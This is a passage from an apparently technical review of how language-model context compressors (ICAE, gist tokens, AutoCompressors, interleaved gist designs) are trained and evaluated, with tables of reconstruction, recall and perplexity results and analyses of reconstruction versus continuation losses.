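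| LoMA on Llama-2-7B | Keys and values from every layer | 262,144 |

For a passage of about 500 tokens, Dodo's 25 slots hold 3.3 million numbers and ICAE's 128 slots hold 0.5 million. Dodo saves time because the decoder attends to fewer positions, but it gives the decoder about six times as many numbers. Its high score at a compression ratio of 20 therefore does not show that it packs text more tightly than ICAE.

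### How errors build up in free decoding

Exact match, as Ge and colleagues use it for recovered text, is the same under teacher forcing and free decoding if the decoder always picks its most likely token. Up to the first error, the decoder's output is the correct text, so its input is the same in both cases. The outputs can differ only after that error, and BLEU depends heavily on whether the decoder can recover from it.

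Suppose a decoder gets 1% of tokens wrong when all the preceding tokens are correct. If it never recovers from its first error, it will restore on average 63% of a 100-token passage and 20% of a 500-token passage. If it instead has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each token after an error, it will restore about 95% at either length. The two decoders could have the same loss under teacher forcing, because that loss only measures predictions made after correct text.

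Teacher forcing gives a decoder no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. During training, the decoder sees the correct preceding words, so it can use them to tell how far it has got in the passage and then take the next word from the slots. In use, it sees the words it has generated, and once it has dropped or invented one, they no longer reliably show its place in the passage. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

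Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, use scheduled sampling to make the decoder rely more on the compressed memory and less on the preceding token. At each position in training, the decoder receives the correct preceding token with probability 1 − p and its own prediction with probability p, but the token it has to produce next stays the same. For example, if it has predicted "red" where the text has "white", it may receive "red" as input and still have to produce "strawberry". Li and colleagues raise p steadily from 0 to 0.5 and stop there because higher values often slow training and make the output less fluent.

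Unlike ICAE's, their compressor outputs discrete symbols from a learned vocabulary of about 8,000 and determines how many to use, with a penalty for straying from a target ratio. The next table gives free-decoding BLEU scores (0 to 100) on Wikipedia text.

| Passage length in tokens | ICAE, teacher forcing | Li and colleagues, scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.46 | 58.24 |
| 200 | 21.88 | 52.23 |
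| 300 | 14.53 | 46.66 |
| 400 | 11.27 | 41.84 |
| 500 | 8.96 | 37.66 |

In the same paper's main reconstruction test at a ratio of 4, presumably with teacher forcing, ICAE scored 98.45 and the new system 99.31. Both systems therefore score much lower when they decode from their own output. The new system's score drops less, but scheduled sampling may not be the reason, because the table compares two different designs. Free-decoding scores for the new system without scheduled sampling would isolate its effect, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

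ICAE's scores in this table also may not apply to the original model. Li and colleagues retrained ICAE on Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of Llama-7b, and used about 1.45 million text segments as reconstruction data. The abstract that Ge and colleagues printed suggests that their larger model could recover from errors, because the text continues correctly after the missing word "language". The model must have decoded this text freely, since under teacher forcing the decoder would have received "language" as its next input and then predicted "models" a second time. A single example cannot show how often the model recovers.

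LoMA avoids the mismatch because its repetition tokens never take each other's output as input, so an error in one position cannot spread to the next. But this also means the memory has to hold even the predictable words.

### The autoencoding stage in current compressors

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *GMSA* that reconstruction remains a common first stage for systems that compress text into vectors, and their own compressor starts with it too. GMSA divides the last layer's outputs for the context into groups and averages each group, instead of using memory tokens. For a compression ratio of 4, each group contains four outputs. Tang and colleagues argue that appended memory tokens draw too heavily on a few prominent words, whereas an average weights every word in the group equally.

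The averaged vectors then pass through one additional transformer layer, which starts as a copy of the decoder's first layer. It is there because a vector from the top of the stack differs from the word vectors that a decoder expects at the bottom, a problem that ICAE leaves for its LoRA adapter to solve. Without this layer, exact match on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, fell from 60.38% to 20.15%. (This is exact match in the question-answering sense.)

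Removing the reconstruction stage lowered scores less, but they still fell substantially, to 48.81% on Natural Questions and from 55.75% to 37.51% on 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. This comparison may overstate the value of reconstruction in particular. GMSA's second stage trains only the decoder, so if Tang and colleagues kept to that rule, the version without reconstruction had a compressor that had never been trained to compress. A first stage based on a continuation loss might have closed some of the gap, but they did not test one.

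After reconstruction training, what the compressor learns depends on which weights the second stage updates. ICAE freezes the decoder, so the task loss updates only the compressor and can make text recovery less accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues update both the compressor and the decoder. In GMSA, the task loss changes only how the decoder reads the slots, so the reconstruction loss alone determines what the compressor writes to them.

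## Gist tokens and summary vectors trained on what comes next

Two methods from 2023 train memory slots without a reconstruction loss. Gist tokens compress a short instruction and are trained on the answer, while AutoCompressor summary vectors compress long documents and are trained on the text that follows. According to *When Less is More*, the usual way to train a compressor now combines reconstruction with prediction of the following text. Both methods are therefore mainly of historical interest, but they show what a memory retains when the loss covers only what comes after the context.

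### How the attention mask forces a prompt through gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, wanted to avoid processing the same instructions for every request. Each of their training examples has a prompt, such as "Translate this to French", usually an input, such as "The cat", and an answer, "Le chat". They insert one or more gist tokens between the prompt and the input and change the attention mask, the rule for which positions can attend to which. The table shows the new mask for a model that reads from left to right. "Yes" covers only the position itself and earlier ones.

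| Position | Attends to the prompt | Attends to the gist tokens | Attends to the input and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Gist tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input and answer | **No** | Yes | Yes |

With an ordinary mask, the cell in bold would also be "yes". Changing it prevents the input and the answer from attending to the prompt. Nothing in "The cat" indicates that the answer should be in French, so the model can get this information only from the gist tokens, whose keys and values it computed while attending to the prompt.

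The loss is the usual one for instruction tuning, −log P(answer | gist tokens, input), which is a task loss as defined in the first section. Its gradient runs from the answer through the keys and values of the gist tokens to the computation that produced them, so the same network learns both to write the compressed memory and to read it. The change to the mask takes about ten lines of code. After training, the software can store the keys and values of the gist tokens and delete those of the prompt.

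The answers in the training data came from versions of GPT-3 that had the full prompt. Mu and colleagues therefore also describe their method as a form of distillation, in which a model with a compressed prompt learns to imitate a model with the full one.

### One gist token in place of a prompt

Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model with a separate encoder and decoder, on about 130,000 examples with 105,000 different prompts. They tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 gist tokens. Extra tokens made little difference, and ten sometimes did worse than one, so they used a single token for the main results. The prompts in the training data average about 20 tokens and a set of human-written prompts averages 26, which gives the reported compression ratio of up to 26. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) points out that a fixed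 number of gist tokens makes the ratio vary with prompt length.

To measure quality, Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each answer with one from a model trained in the same way but with an ordinary mask. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. The researchers also trained a model that never received the prompt.

| Test prompts | LLaMA-7B, gist token | LLaMA-7B, no prompt | FLAN-T5-XXL, gist token | FLAN-T5-XXL, no prompt |
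|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, with new inputs | 48.6% | 31.5% | 50.8% | 29.7% |
| New, from the same source | 49.7% | 25.4% | 46.2% | 25.6% |
| New, written by people | 45.8% | 22.2% | 42.5% | 29.6% |

Human judges compared answers to 100 of the human-written prompts, and the win rates were 52.3% for LLaMA-7B and 40.6% for FLAN-T5-XXL. By this measure, replacing a typical prompt with a single gist token lowered answer quality little for LLaMA-7B and more clearly for FLAN-T5-XXL.

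Mu and colleagues give examples of two ways the gist models failed. One prompt listed seven categories for news headlines, and the correct choice was "Arts & Culture", but the gist model answered "Culture". Another prompt requested an example of an automatic table of contents, and the gist model repeated the same heading for hundreds of tokens. The model with the full prompt made neither mistake.

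The training data probably explains the loss of detail better than a lack of space does, at least in LLaMA-7B, where the keys and values of one gist token hold 262,144 numbers. For most prompts, a gist token that carries only the general task, such as sorting a headline by topic, is enough for a good answer. Keeping the exact wording of a list reduces the training loss only when the answer has to repeat it.

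Gist tokens reduced computation by 40% compared with processing the full prompt again each time. Compared with caching the full prompt's keys and values, they saved only 0.11% of the computation and 1% of the time for LLaMA-7B. Their main benefit over ordinary caching is that they need less storage, since each cached token takes up about a megabyte in that model.

### Segments and summary vectors in AutoCompressors

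In *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023) turned ordinary language models into AutoCompressors, which read a long document in segments. Fifty special tokens at the end of each segment produce 50 summary vectors, in the same way that the in-context autoencoder's memory tokens produce its slots. The model then reads the next segment with these vectors prepended.

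For a document of 8,192 tokens in four equal segments, the process is:

1. The model reads segment 1 and produces 50 summary vectors.
2. It reads those 50 vectors and segment 2, and produces 50 more.
3. It reads all 100 vectors and segment 3, and produces another 50.
4. It reads all 150 vectors and segment 4.

By the last step, 150 vectors stand in for 6,144 tokens, a compression ratio of about 41. Chevalier and colleagues use the term summary accumulation for keeping the vectors from every earlier segment. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), the design they started from, passes on only the most recent set, so information from segment 1 is lost unless each step copies it into the new vectors. In an AutoCompressor, segment 4 can read segment 1's original vectors directly.

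Training uses a continuation loss over the whole document:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(token t of segment i | earlier tokens of segment i, summary vectors of segments 1 to i−1)

N is the total number of tokens. The summary vectors of segment 1 affect this loss only through predictions in segment 2 and later. Segment 1's tokens also count towards the loss, but the model predicts them before it has produced any summary vectors, so it is never trained to recover them from those vectors.

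To save hardware memory during training, Chevalier and colleagues stop the gradients of the summary vectors after two compression steps. The model still reads the old vectors when it processes later segments, but the losses on those segments no longer affect how it learns to write them. This assumes that predicting the adjacent segment is enough to teach the model what to store. With 20 segments and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training an AutoCompressor took 38 gigabytes of memory, compared with 54 for RMT.

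### What the summary vectors add to prediction

The largest AutoCompressor is a Llama-2-7B model with a LoRA adapter. The next table compares its perplexity on the final 2,048 tokens of a document with the perplexity of a version of the same model that reads the preceding text in full. Chevalier and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same data.

| Preceding tokens | Full text | Summary vectors | Number of vectors |
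|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0 |
| 128 | 5.19 | 5.23 | 50 |
| 512 | 5.06 | 5.16 | 50 |
| 2,048 | 4.88 | 5.11 | 50 |
| 4,096 | 4.80 | 5.08 | 100 |
| 6,144 | 4.76 | 5.07 | 150 |

With 6,144 preceding tokens, the full text lowers perplexity by 0.64 and the summary vectors lower it by 0.33. The 150 vectors lower perplexity about as much as 512 tokens of plain text. The nearest 2,048 tokens account for 0.29 of the vectors' 0.33 reduction.

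Chevalier and colleagues looked at which predictions improved most. In their hand-picked examples, these were often names, dates and places that the model could copy from the earlier text. Others were words that did not appear there but fit its subject. The vectors were also tested on classification tasks, where they replaced worked examples in the prompt. On 8 of 11 tasks, they gave higher accuracy than 750 tokens of plain examples, though some of the best scores used 100 or 150 vectors, made from two or three times as many examples.

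*AdmTree* (2025) later reported that AutoCompressor failed on contexts longer than about 6,000 tokens when it had to retrieve information about the first of many topics. This may be partly because Chevalier and colleagues trained their Llama-2 model on sequences of 6,144 tokens.

### Which design choices mattered

Chevalier and colleagues also tested the design on a smaller model, OPT-2.7B. Its perplexity was 6.28 without any preceding text. With one, two and three compressed segments, the AutoCompressor reached 5.98, 5.94 and 5.93, while RMT reached 6.02, 6.02 and 6.01. The two methods differ in several ways, but removing summary accumulation alone also worsened results when there was more than one compressed segment. Randomly varying segment length during training helped too, especially with short segments.

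Stopping the gradients did not raise perplexity. But the test used at most three compressed segments, and perplexity depends mainly on nearby text, so the result provides little evidence about details that become useful only much later.

The number of summary vectors had a surprisingly small effect. The table gives perplexity over all the test domains.

| Vectors per segment | No compressed text | 6,144 compressed tokens | Improvement |
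|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.36 | 7.00 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 7.37 | 6.93 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 7.41 | 6.95 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 7.00 | 0.48 |

Chevalier and colleagues conclude that 50 vectors work best. The last column, derived from their figures, shows that larger summaries help slightly more, but the models that use them are worse at predicting text without any summary. Doubling the number of vectors from 50 to 100 adds only 0.04 to the improvement, whereas the in-context autoencoder recovered a 500-token passage far better with 128 slots than with 64.

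Chevalier and colleagues suspect that the training signal is weak because language models already predict most tokens well from the uncompressed text of the current segment. *UniGist* (2025) supports this explanation with its finding that most tokens in natural text, such as textbooks, attend little to anything before the current segment. A continuation loss averages over all tokens, so the few that depend on the compressed memory have little influence on it. A reconstruction loss avoids this dilution because it scores only tokens from the text that the memory replaced.

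### Recall in three gist-based designs

In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such memories replace the full text. They use "gist token" for any special token that stores compressed context, and they compare three designs. Suppose a segment has four tokens, x₁ to x₄, and the compression ratio is 2:

- **Appended, final outputs.** The order is x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ g₁ g₂, and the memory consists of the last layer's outputs for g₁ and g₂, as in AutoCompressors.
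- **Appended, keys and values.** The order is the same, but the memory consists of the keys and values from every layer, as in Mu and colleagues' method.
- **Interleaved, keys and values.** The order is x₁ x₂ g₁ x₃ x₄ g₂, so each gist token comes right after the tokens it mainly has to represent. This design comes from an earlier system called Activation Beacon.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each design on 3 billion tokens of general text, using the ordinary next-token loss. Even the design taken from Mu and colleagues therefore learned from continuations here rather than from answers. Segments were 2,048 tokens long. The table shows results at a compression ratio of 4.

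| Task | Full attention | Appended, final outputs | Appended, keys and values | Interleaved, keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on retrieved documents | 61.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 60.6 |
| Questions on long documents | 41.6 | 35.2 | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 29.4 | 36.0 | 70.6 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 23.4 |
| Exact recall of inserted items | 93.9 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 40.6 |

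The interleaved model answers questions nearly as well as full attention, but its score for exact recall is less than half that of full attention. This gap barely shows in the next-token loss. On Proof-Pile, a collection of mathematical text, the interleaved model's perplexity was about 0.1 higher than full attention's.

The two appended designs recall little at any ratio. At a ratio of 32, they score 11.1 and 12.2 on exact recall, almost the same as with eight times as many slots. Slot position cannot fully explain this, because the in-context autoencoder also appends its slots and stores only final outputs, yet it restored 500-token passages almost intact at a similar ratio. It used shorter segments and a different base model, but it was also trained with a reconstruction loss.

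### A probe for the original text

Deng and colleagues next tested directly whether the original text could be recovered from the gist tokens. They trained a separate decoder, called a probe, on the gist tokens of the trained interleaved model to restore the tokens each one represents, which is four tokens at a ratio of 4. One probe was a complete 8-billion-parameter language model and the other had a single transformer layer. The table gives the share of tokens each probe restored correctly on a collection of books after 2,000 training steps.

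| Compression ratio | One-layer probe | 8-billion-parameter probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.9% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 19.2% | 39.9% |
| 16 | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 10.0% |

Four tokens from Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 take up at most 68 bits, and a gist token holds 65,536 numbers. The gist token therefore had ample room for the exact words, but training had not led the model to store them there.

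The figures only approximate how much the memory holds. They could overstate it, because the larger probe can guess some tokens from its knowledge of language. They could also understate it, since 2,000 steps may not be enough to learn to read the gist tokens, and some information about a word may sit in a neighbouring gist token.

### Three ways in which recall fails

Deng and colleagues identify three patterns of failure, which they call "lost by the boundary", "lost if surprise" and "lost along the way".

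The boundary failure occurs at the start of a new segment, when the model has just compressed everything before it and has no uncompressed text nearby. They kept only the last part of the context, varied its length, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score was 49.8 with 1,024 tokens of context, 31.9 with 2,048, 49.1 with 3,072 and 31.8 with 4,096. Each segment holds 2,048 tokens, so adding context made the model's answers worse when the extra text ended at a boundary. Chevalier and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in AutoCompressors, which did worse than full attention at the start of a segment and better towards the end.

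To test recall of surprising details, Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence into a document about a person. The sentence gave the "special food", such as a beef burger, of either that person or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". The model then had to name the food.

| Compression ratio | Sentence about the document's subject | Sentence about Mr. Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| 8 | 50.7% | 35.8% |
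| 16 | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| 32 | 19.6% | 16.8% |

At a compression ratio of 4, the two versions are equally easy, so the question about Mr. Tree is not inherently harder. The difference appears only with stronger compression. A continuation loss should produce this pattern, because ordinary text tends to return to its main subject and seldom to a stray remark.

The third failure is in copying long strings exactly. The compressed model had to repeat a random 32-digit identifier. It got the first 8 digits right 77.3% of the time, the first 16 right 52.5% of the time and all 32 right 38.2% of the time. Three models with full attention each had the same success rate at all three lengths, so once they found the start of the identifier, they copied the rest without error. The compressed model's results roughly fit a constant error rate of about 3% per digit, which would give 60% for 16 digits and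 36% for 32. Deng and colleagues attribute the errors to the string being scattered over many gist tokens.

### Adding a small reconstruction loss

Deng and colleagues' first remedy adds a reconstruction loss, weighted by 0.1, to the next-token loss. During training, a one-layer decoder receives one gist token at a time and is trained to restore the tokens between it and the previous gist token. The decoder is deliberately weak so that it relies more on the memory than on what it has learned about language. Unlike the losses in the Compressive Transformer, this one also trains the main network. The targets come from the data, so the network cannot change them.

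Their second remedy keeps the next-token loss but gives more weight to tokens that depend on earlier segments. To find them, an ordinary model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from the current segment alone. The more the full context helps, the more the token should count, up to a limit. (The printed formula divides the two probabilities the other way round, which would favour the tokens that need the earlier context least, so this is presumably a misprint.)

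The table shows the effect on exact recall in the interleaved model. Full attention scores 93.9.

| Compression ratio | Neither remedy | Reconstruction loss | Reweighted tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.6 | 62.0 | 54.3 | 62.1 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| 16 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| 32 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

At a compression ratio of 4, the reconstruction loss closes 40% of the gap to full attention and adds 9.8% to training time. At ratios of 16 and 32, it brings hardly any improvement. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, calls this the most rigorous study of gist compression and also notes that the remedies narrow the gap but don't close it.

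Scores on the other tasks changed less. At a ratio of 4, the reconstruction loss raised the score for ranking documents from 23.4 to 27.4 and changed the question-answering scores by half a point or less. It also reduced the boundary failure, raising GSM8K from 31.9 to 34.3 with 2,048 tokens of context. With stronger compression, it lowered the score for learning from many examples from 49.3 to 47.1 at a ratio of 16 and from 36.4 to 34.1 at a ratio of 32, while reweighting raised the same scores to 55.5 and 43.6. One possible reason is that storing exact wording leaves less room for information that is more useful for the task.

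The gain in recall may also depend on context length. In a separate test, a compressed model scored 62.1 on recall with contexts of 16,000 tokens, the length used in training, but 34.9 with 32,000. The score with full attention fell much less, from 93.9 to 88.7.

Reweighting alone provides almost two thirds of the improvement in recall at a ratio of 4, although its loss does not measure how well the context can be recovered. Recall also rose, from 54.1 to 66.3, when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed model on long-document tasks and synthetic data. (They do not explain why it started higher than the 40.6 in their main results.) A loss on later text can therefore preserve exact details too, if enough of that text depends on them, which is seldom the case in general web text.

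## What a reconstruction loss keeps and drops

Leaving a word out of the memory raises the reconstruction loss more when the decoder is worse at predicting that word without it. Suppose a decoder with no memory gives "America" a probability of 0.99 after "the United States of", and gives the surname of a witness in a court report a probability of 0.001. Leaving out "America" adds 0.01 to the loss, while leaving out the surname adds 6.9. A memory with room for only one of them therefore gets a much lower loss by storing the surname.

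In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) explicitly aim for a compressed memory that covers the unpredictable tokens while the decoder supplies the predictable ones. They measure compression by adding the bits stored in the memory to the decoder's remaining loss. One of their small autoencoders restored 512-token passages with a loss of 0.3 per token, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary language model trained with the same amount of computation. But its memory held 1,024 numbers, which they count at 4 bits each, or 8 bits per token. In the units of the loss, that adds 5.5 per token, for a total of 5.8. A reconstruction loss includes only the 0.3, so it doesn't penalize the compressor for using all the space the designer allows.

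### The entropy decomposition

*Data Distribution Matters* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the lowest loss a compressor can reach into two terms. The first is the entropy of the data, which is the average loss of a perfect predictor of such text. The second is the mismatch, which is the extra loss because a frozen decoder cannot produce the right probabilities, whatever memory it receives. The paper measures this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one probability distribution when the data follow another.

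Taken literally, their formula says that no compressor can push the loss below the entropy of the data. That would be true if the memory were the same for every text. A real compressor writes a different memory for each text, which removes some of the uncertainty, so the formula needs a third term. With C for the context and M for the compressed memory, as before:

loss = H(C) − I(C; M) + mismatch

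H(C) is the entropy of the data. I(C; M), the mutual information, is the average amount by which the memory reduces uncertainty about the context. The mismatch is now the average KL divergence between the true distribution of contexts that share a memory and the decoder's distribution given that memory. The loss can go below the entropy, as it does for the in-context autoencoder (ICAE). Its loss on ordinary text was about 0.01 per token, whereas Llama-7b has a loss of about 2.2 when it continues such text. English is far too unpredictable for its entropy to be close to 0.01 per token.

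For example, suppose four contexts are equally likely, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The memory records only whether the context is one of the first two or one of the last two, which removes 0.69 of the entropy and leaves 0.69. A decoder that splits its probability evenly within the correct pair has an average loss of 0.69. One that puts 90% on one member of each pair, because that text resembles its training data, has an average loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 is mismatch. If the memory identified the context completely and the decoder could read it, the loss would be zero.

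### Compressors and decoders trained on different text

To study the mismatch, Lv and colleagues trained their own models so that they would know the training data. The models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on 50 billion tokens. One dataset was all web text, and the most technical was five-sixths scientific papers, computer code and mathematics problems. They then paired the models, following ICAE's design with a frozen decoder, 128 slots and a compression ratio of 4, and trained the compressor on reconstruction alone. The table gives BLEU scores (0 to 100) for pairs of 500-million-parameter models.

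| Compressor's original data | Decoder's original data | Restoring web text | Restoring mostly technical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 42.1 | – |
| Technical | Web | 34.7 | 13.4 |
| Web | Technical | 27.0 | 9.7 |
| Technical | Technical | – | 14.2 |

In each column, the compressor and decoder in the best pair were both first trained on the kind of text they have to restore. In an extreme case, Lv and colleagues paired a compressor trained on web text with a decoder trained on random characters. The decoder produced only random characters, and all scores were close to zero.

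They also conclude that the decoder's match with the text matters more than the compressor's. The web column supports this, but in the technical column the pair with the mismatched decoder beats the pair with the mismatched compressor. A test with two published models, Qwen2.5 and its version for code, also contradicts the claim. On web text, BLEU was 80.0 with the general model as both compressor and decoder, 72.3 with the code model as decoder, and 64.6 with the code model as compressor. The experiments show that a mismatch on either side lowers reconstruction quality, but they don't establish which side matters more.

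A larger decoder does not reliably improve reconstruction. With a compressor trained on technical data and a decoder trained on web data, doubling the decoder to 1 billion parameters raised BLEU on web text from 34.7 to 45.1 but lowered it on technical text from 13.4 to 7.9.

Lv and colleagues found no clear relation between how well the decoder predicts a text and how well the text is restored. This fits poorly with the simple account of what memory has to supply, because if the decoder fills in whatever it can predict, texts it predicts well should be easier to restore. Restoration was worse for texts that the compressor's original model predicted poorly. Perhaps a compressor has to model a text well before it can select what to store. The formula leaves this out because it takes the memory as given.

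### Two features and room for one

A loss also determines what a compressor drops when the memory is too small. Suppose a context consists of two independent numbers, A with a variance of 4 and B with a variance of 1, both with a mean of zero. The memory can hold one number. The decoder's best guess for the missing number is zero, and the expected squared error equals that number's variance. Keeping A leaves an error of 1 and keeping B leaves an error of 4, so a compressor that minimizes squared error keeps A.

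Suppose a later session needs one of the two numbers, and the probability that it needs B is q. If the memory holds A, the expected error is q × 1. If it holds B, the expected error is (1 − q) × 4. Keeping B is better only when 4(1 − q) < q, or q > 0.8.

| Probability that the question is about B | Expected error if memory keeps A | Expected error if memory keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
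| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Storing a weighted sum of A and B does not help, because its expected error always lies between those of the two pure choices.

Over most of the range, the reconstruction loss leads to the right choice, but only because A happens to vary more. The loss does not depend on the probability q, so training would still favour A even if every later question were about B. A task loss would depend on q through the share of training prompts about B.

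Which variable the loss keeps also depends on units. If a change of units tripled B's values, its variance would be 9 and the reconstruction loss would keep B instead, although its meaning had not changed. This matters for losses on hidden activations, because an activation's scale need not reflect its importance. The Compressive Transformer's attention-reconstruction loss is more selective because it counts only errors that change the layer's attention output.

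For text, the increase in loss depends on how unpredictable the dropped content is, rather than on its variance. If the memory drops a random 20-digit tracking code and each digit is one token, the loss rises by 20 × ln 10, or about 46. If it drops the "not" from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", and the decoder gives "not" a probability of 0.1, the loss rises by about 2.3. Dropping the tracking code raises the loss twenty times as much, regardless of which detail a reader will need.

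### Ordinary, shifted and random text

Ge and colleagues tested how much ICAE depends on text being ordinary by compressing three kinds of 512-token passages into 128 slots. They made the second kind by adding 1 to the ID of every token in normal text, which replaced each token with the next one in the vocabulary list. BLEU is again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Passage | Loss per token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
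| Normal text | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Normal text with every token number raised by one | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Random tokens | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The failure on random tokens has two possible causes. Random text contains more information than normal text, so the slots might be too small for it, or it might be unlike anything the models were trained to handle. The shifted text separates these explanations. Subtracting 1 from each number recovers the original, so the shifted passage contains exactly as much information as the normal one. H(C) in the decomposition is therefore unchanged, but BLEU falls from 99.3 to 3.5.

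After the shift, the text no longer matches the models' predictions. The preceding words look like nonsense and lead the decoder to predict the wrong continuations, so the slots have to supply almost all the information and also override those predictions. The compressor comes from the same Llama model, so it could also cause part of the failure, and the test can't separate its contribution from the decoder's.

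Similar but smaller substitutions appear even when restoration works. In the abstract that Ge and colleagues give as an example, the model restores "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves", and "supports our understanding" as "supports our findings". A language model would assign both replacements high probability in a scientific abstract.

### How much a single vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of memory vectors without a compressor. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text correctly. Tuning a vector separately for each text is much too slow for ordinary use, but it shows what a decoder can recover from one vector if the right vector is found.

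*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* counts a text as stored if the model correctly predicts at least 99% of its tokens under teacher forcing. By this standard, a single vector in Llama-3.1-8B held up to 1,568 tokens from a book. The paper calls this lossless, but the threshold allows up to 15 errors in a text of that length, and one error could lead to many more when the model generates from its own output.

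The number of tokens is a poor measure of capacity, because the model can predict many of them without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the cross-entropy removed: the total loss on the text without the vector minus the total loss with it. They applied this to books, to fan fiction published after the models' release, and to sequences of random English words. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are:

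| Text | Longest text stored, in tokens | Cross-entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The vector stores only half as many tokens from random text as from books, but it removes nearly the same amount of cross-entropy. Its capacity is therefore close to a fixed amount of cross-entropy, and more book tokens fit because the model already predicts them better without the vector. If a text's total loss without the vector is below this capacity, the vector can store the text almost completely. With longer texts, the vector still removes about the same amount, and the rest of the loss remains. Results for new fan fiction, which the model cannot have memorized, are almost the same as those for books, which suggests that the book results don't depend on memorization.

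ICAE's failure on random text is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. A single tuned vector in a model of similar size held 792 random-word tokens, whereas ICAE had 128 vectors for 512 tokens. The models differ, and random words are somewhat easier than random tokens because a word often spans several tokens. But Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Vectors that can reconstruct random text therefore exist, but a compressor trained on normal text does not find them.

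ICAE's losses suggest the same thing. If Ge and colleagues drew their random tokens evenly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, no model without memory could have an expected loss below 10.4 per token. With the memory slots, the loss was 4.55, so the memory reduced it by at least 5.8 per token. For normal text, the memory had to reduce the loss by only about 2.2. The slots apparently carried more information about the random passage than about the normal one. They narrowed each random token from 32,000 candidates to the equivalent of about 95, but BLEU was still 0.2 because a guess among 95 candidates is seldom right.

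None of this shows that a model can do anything with such a vector except recite the text, which the next section takes up.

### Larger compressors and changed facts

*When Less is More* reports that the largest compressors preserve a context less faithfully than smaller ones, although larger models might be expected to do better. The researchers trained 27 compressors from nine models, using five sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four sizes of LLaMA-3.2 (1 to 90 billion). They trained each model at compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64, which turned 256 tokens of web text into 64, 16 or 4 slots. In the main tests, all the compressors used the same frozen 8-billion-parameter LLaMA decoder. The training loss combined a reconstruction loss with a continuation loss, so the results do not isolate the effect of reconstruction.

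Besides BLEU, the study uses two sets of questions. One set uses 1,954 passages that contradict common knowledge, such as a passage in which Einstein was born in France. An answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. If it follows common knowledge instead, the researchers call the error knowledge overwriting. The other set has about 21,000 questions on details of wording and structure, including who did what to whom, what a pronoun refers to, and which exceptions a sentence makes. Errors on these questions count as semantic drift. In one example, a large compressor changed a "blue-banded bee" to a honey bee and reversed a description of bees shaking pollen loose from flowers, so that the flowers shook pollen onto the bees.

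The table shows the results at a compression ratio of 4. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Compressor | BLEU | Facts that contradict common knowledge | Wording and structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
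| LLaMA 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

LLaMA 90B has a higher BLEU score than LLaMA 3B (0.97 vs. 0.90) but answers fewer of the questions on unusual facts correctly (71% vs. 83%). Both use the same decoder, so the difference has to come from what the compressors write into the slots.

At this ratio, compressor size makes almost no difference up to 8 billion parameters for Qwen3 and 3 billion for LLaMA, and scores decline only above those sizes. At a ratio of 64, very small compressors also do badly. Qwen3 0.6B and 32B both score 0.52 on unusual facts, while the 4B version scores 0.62.

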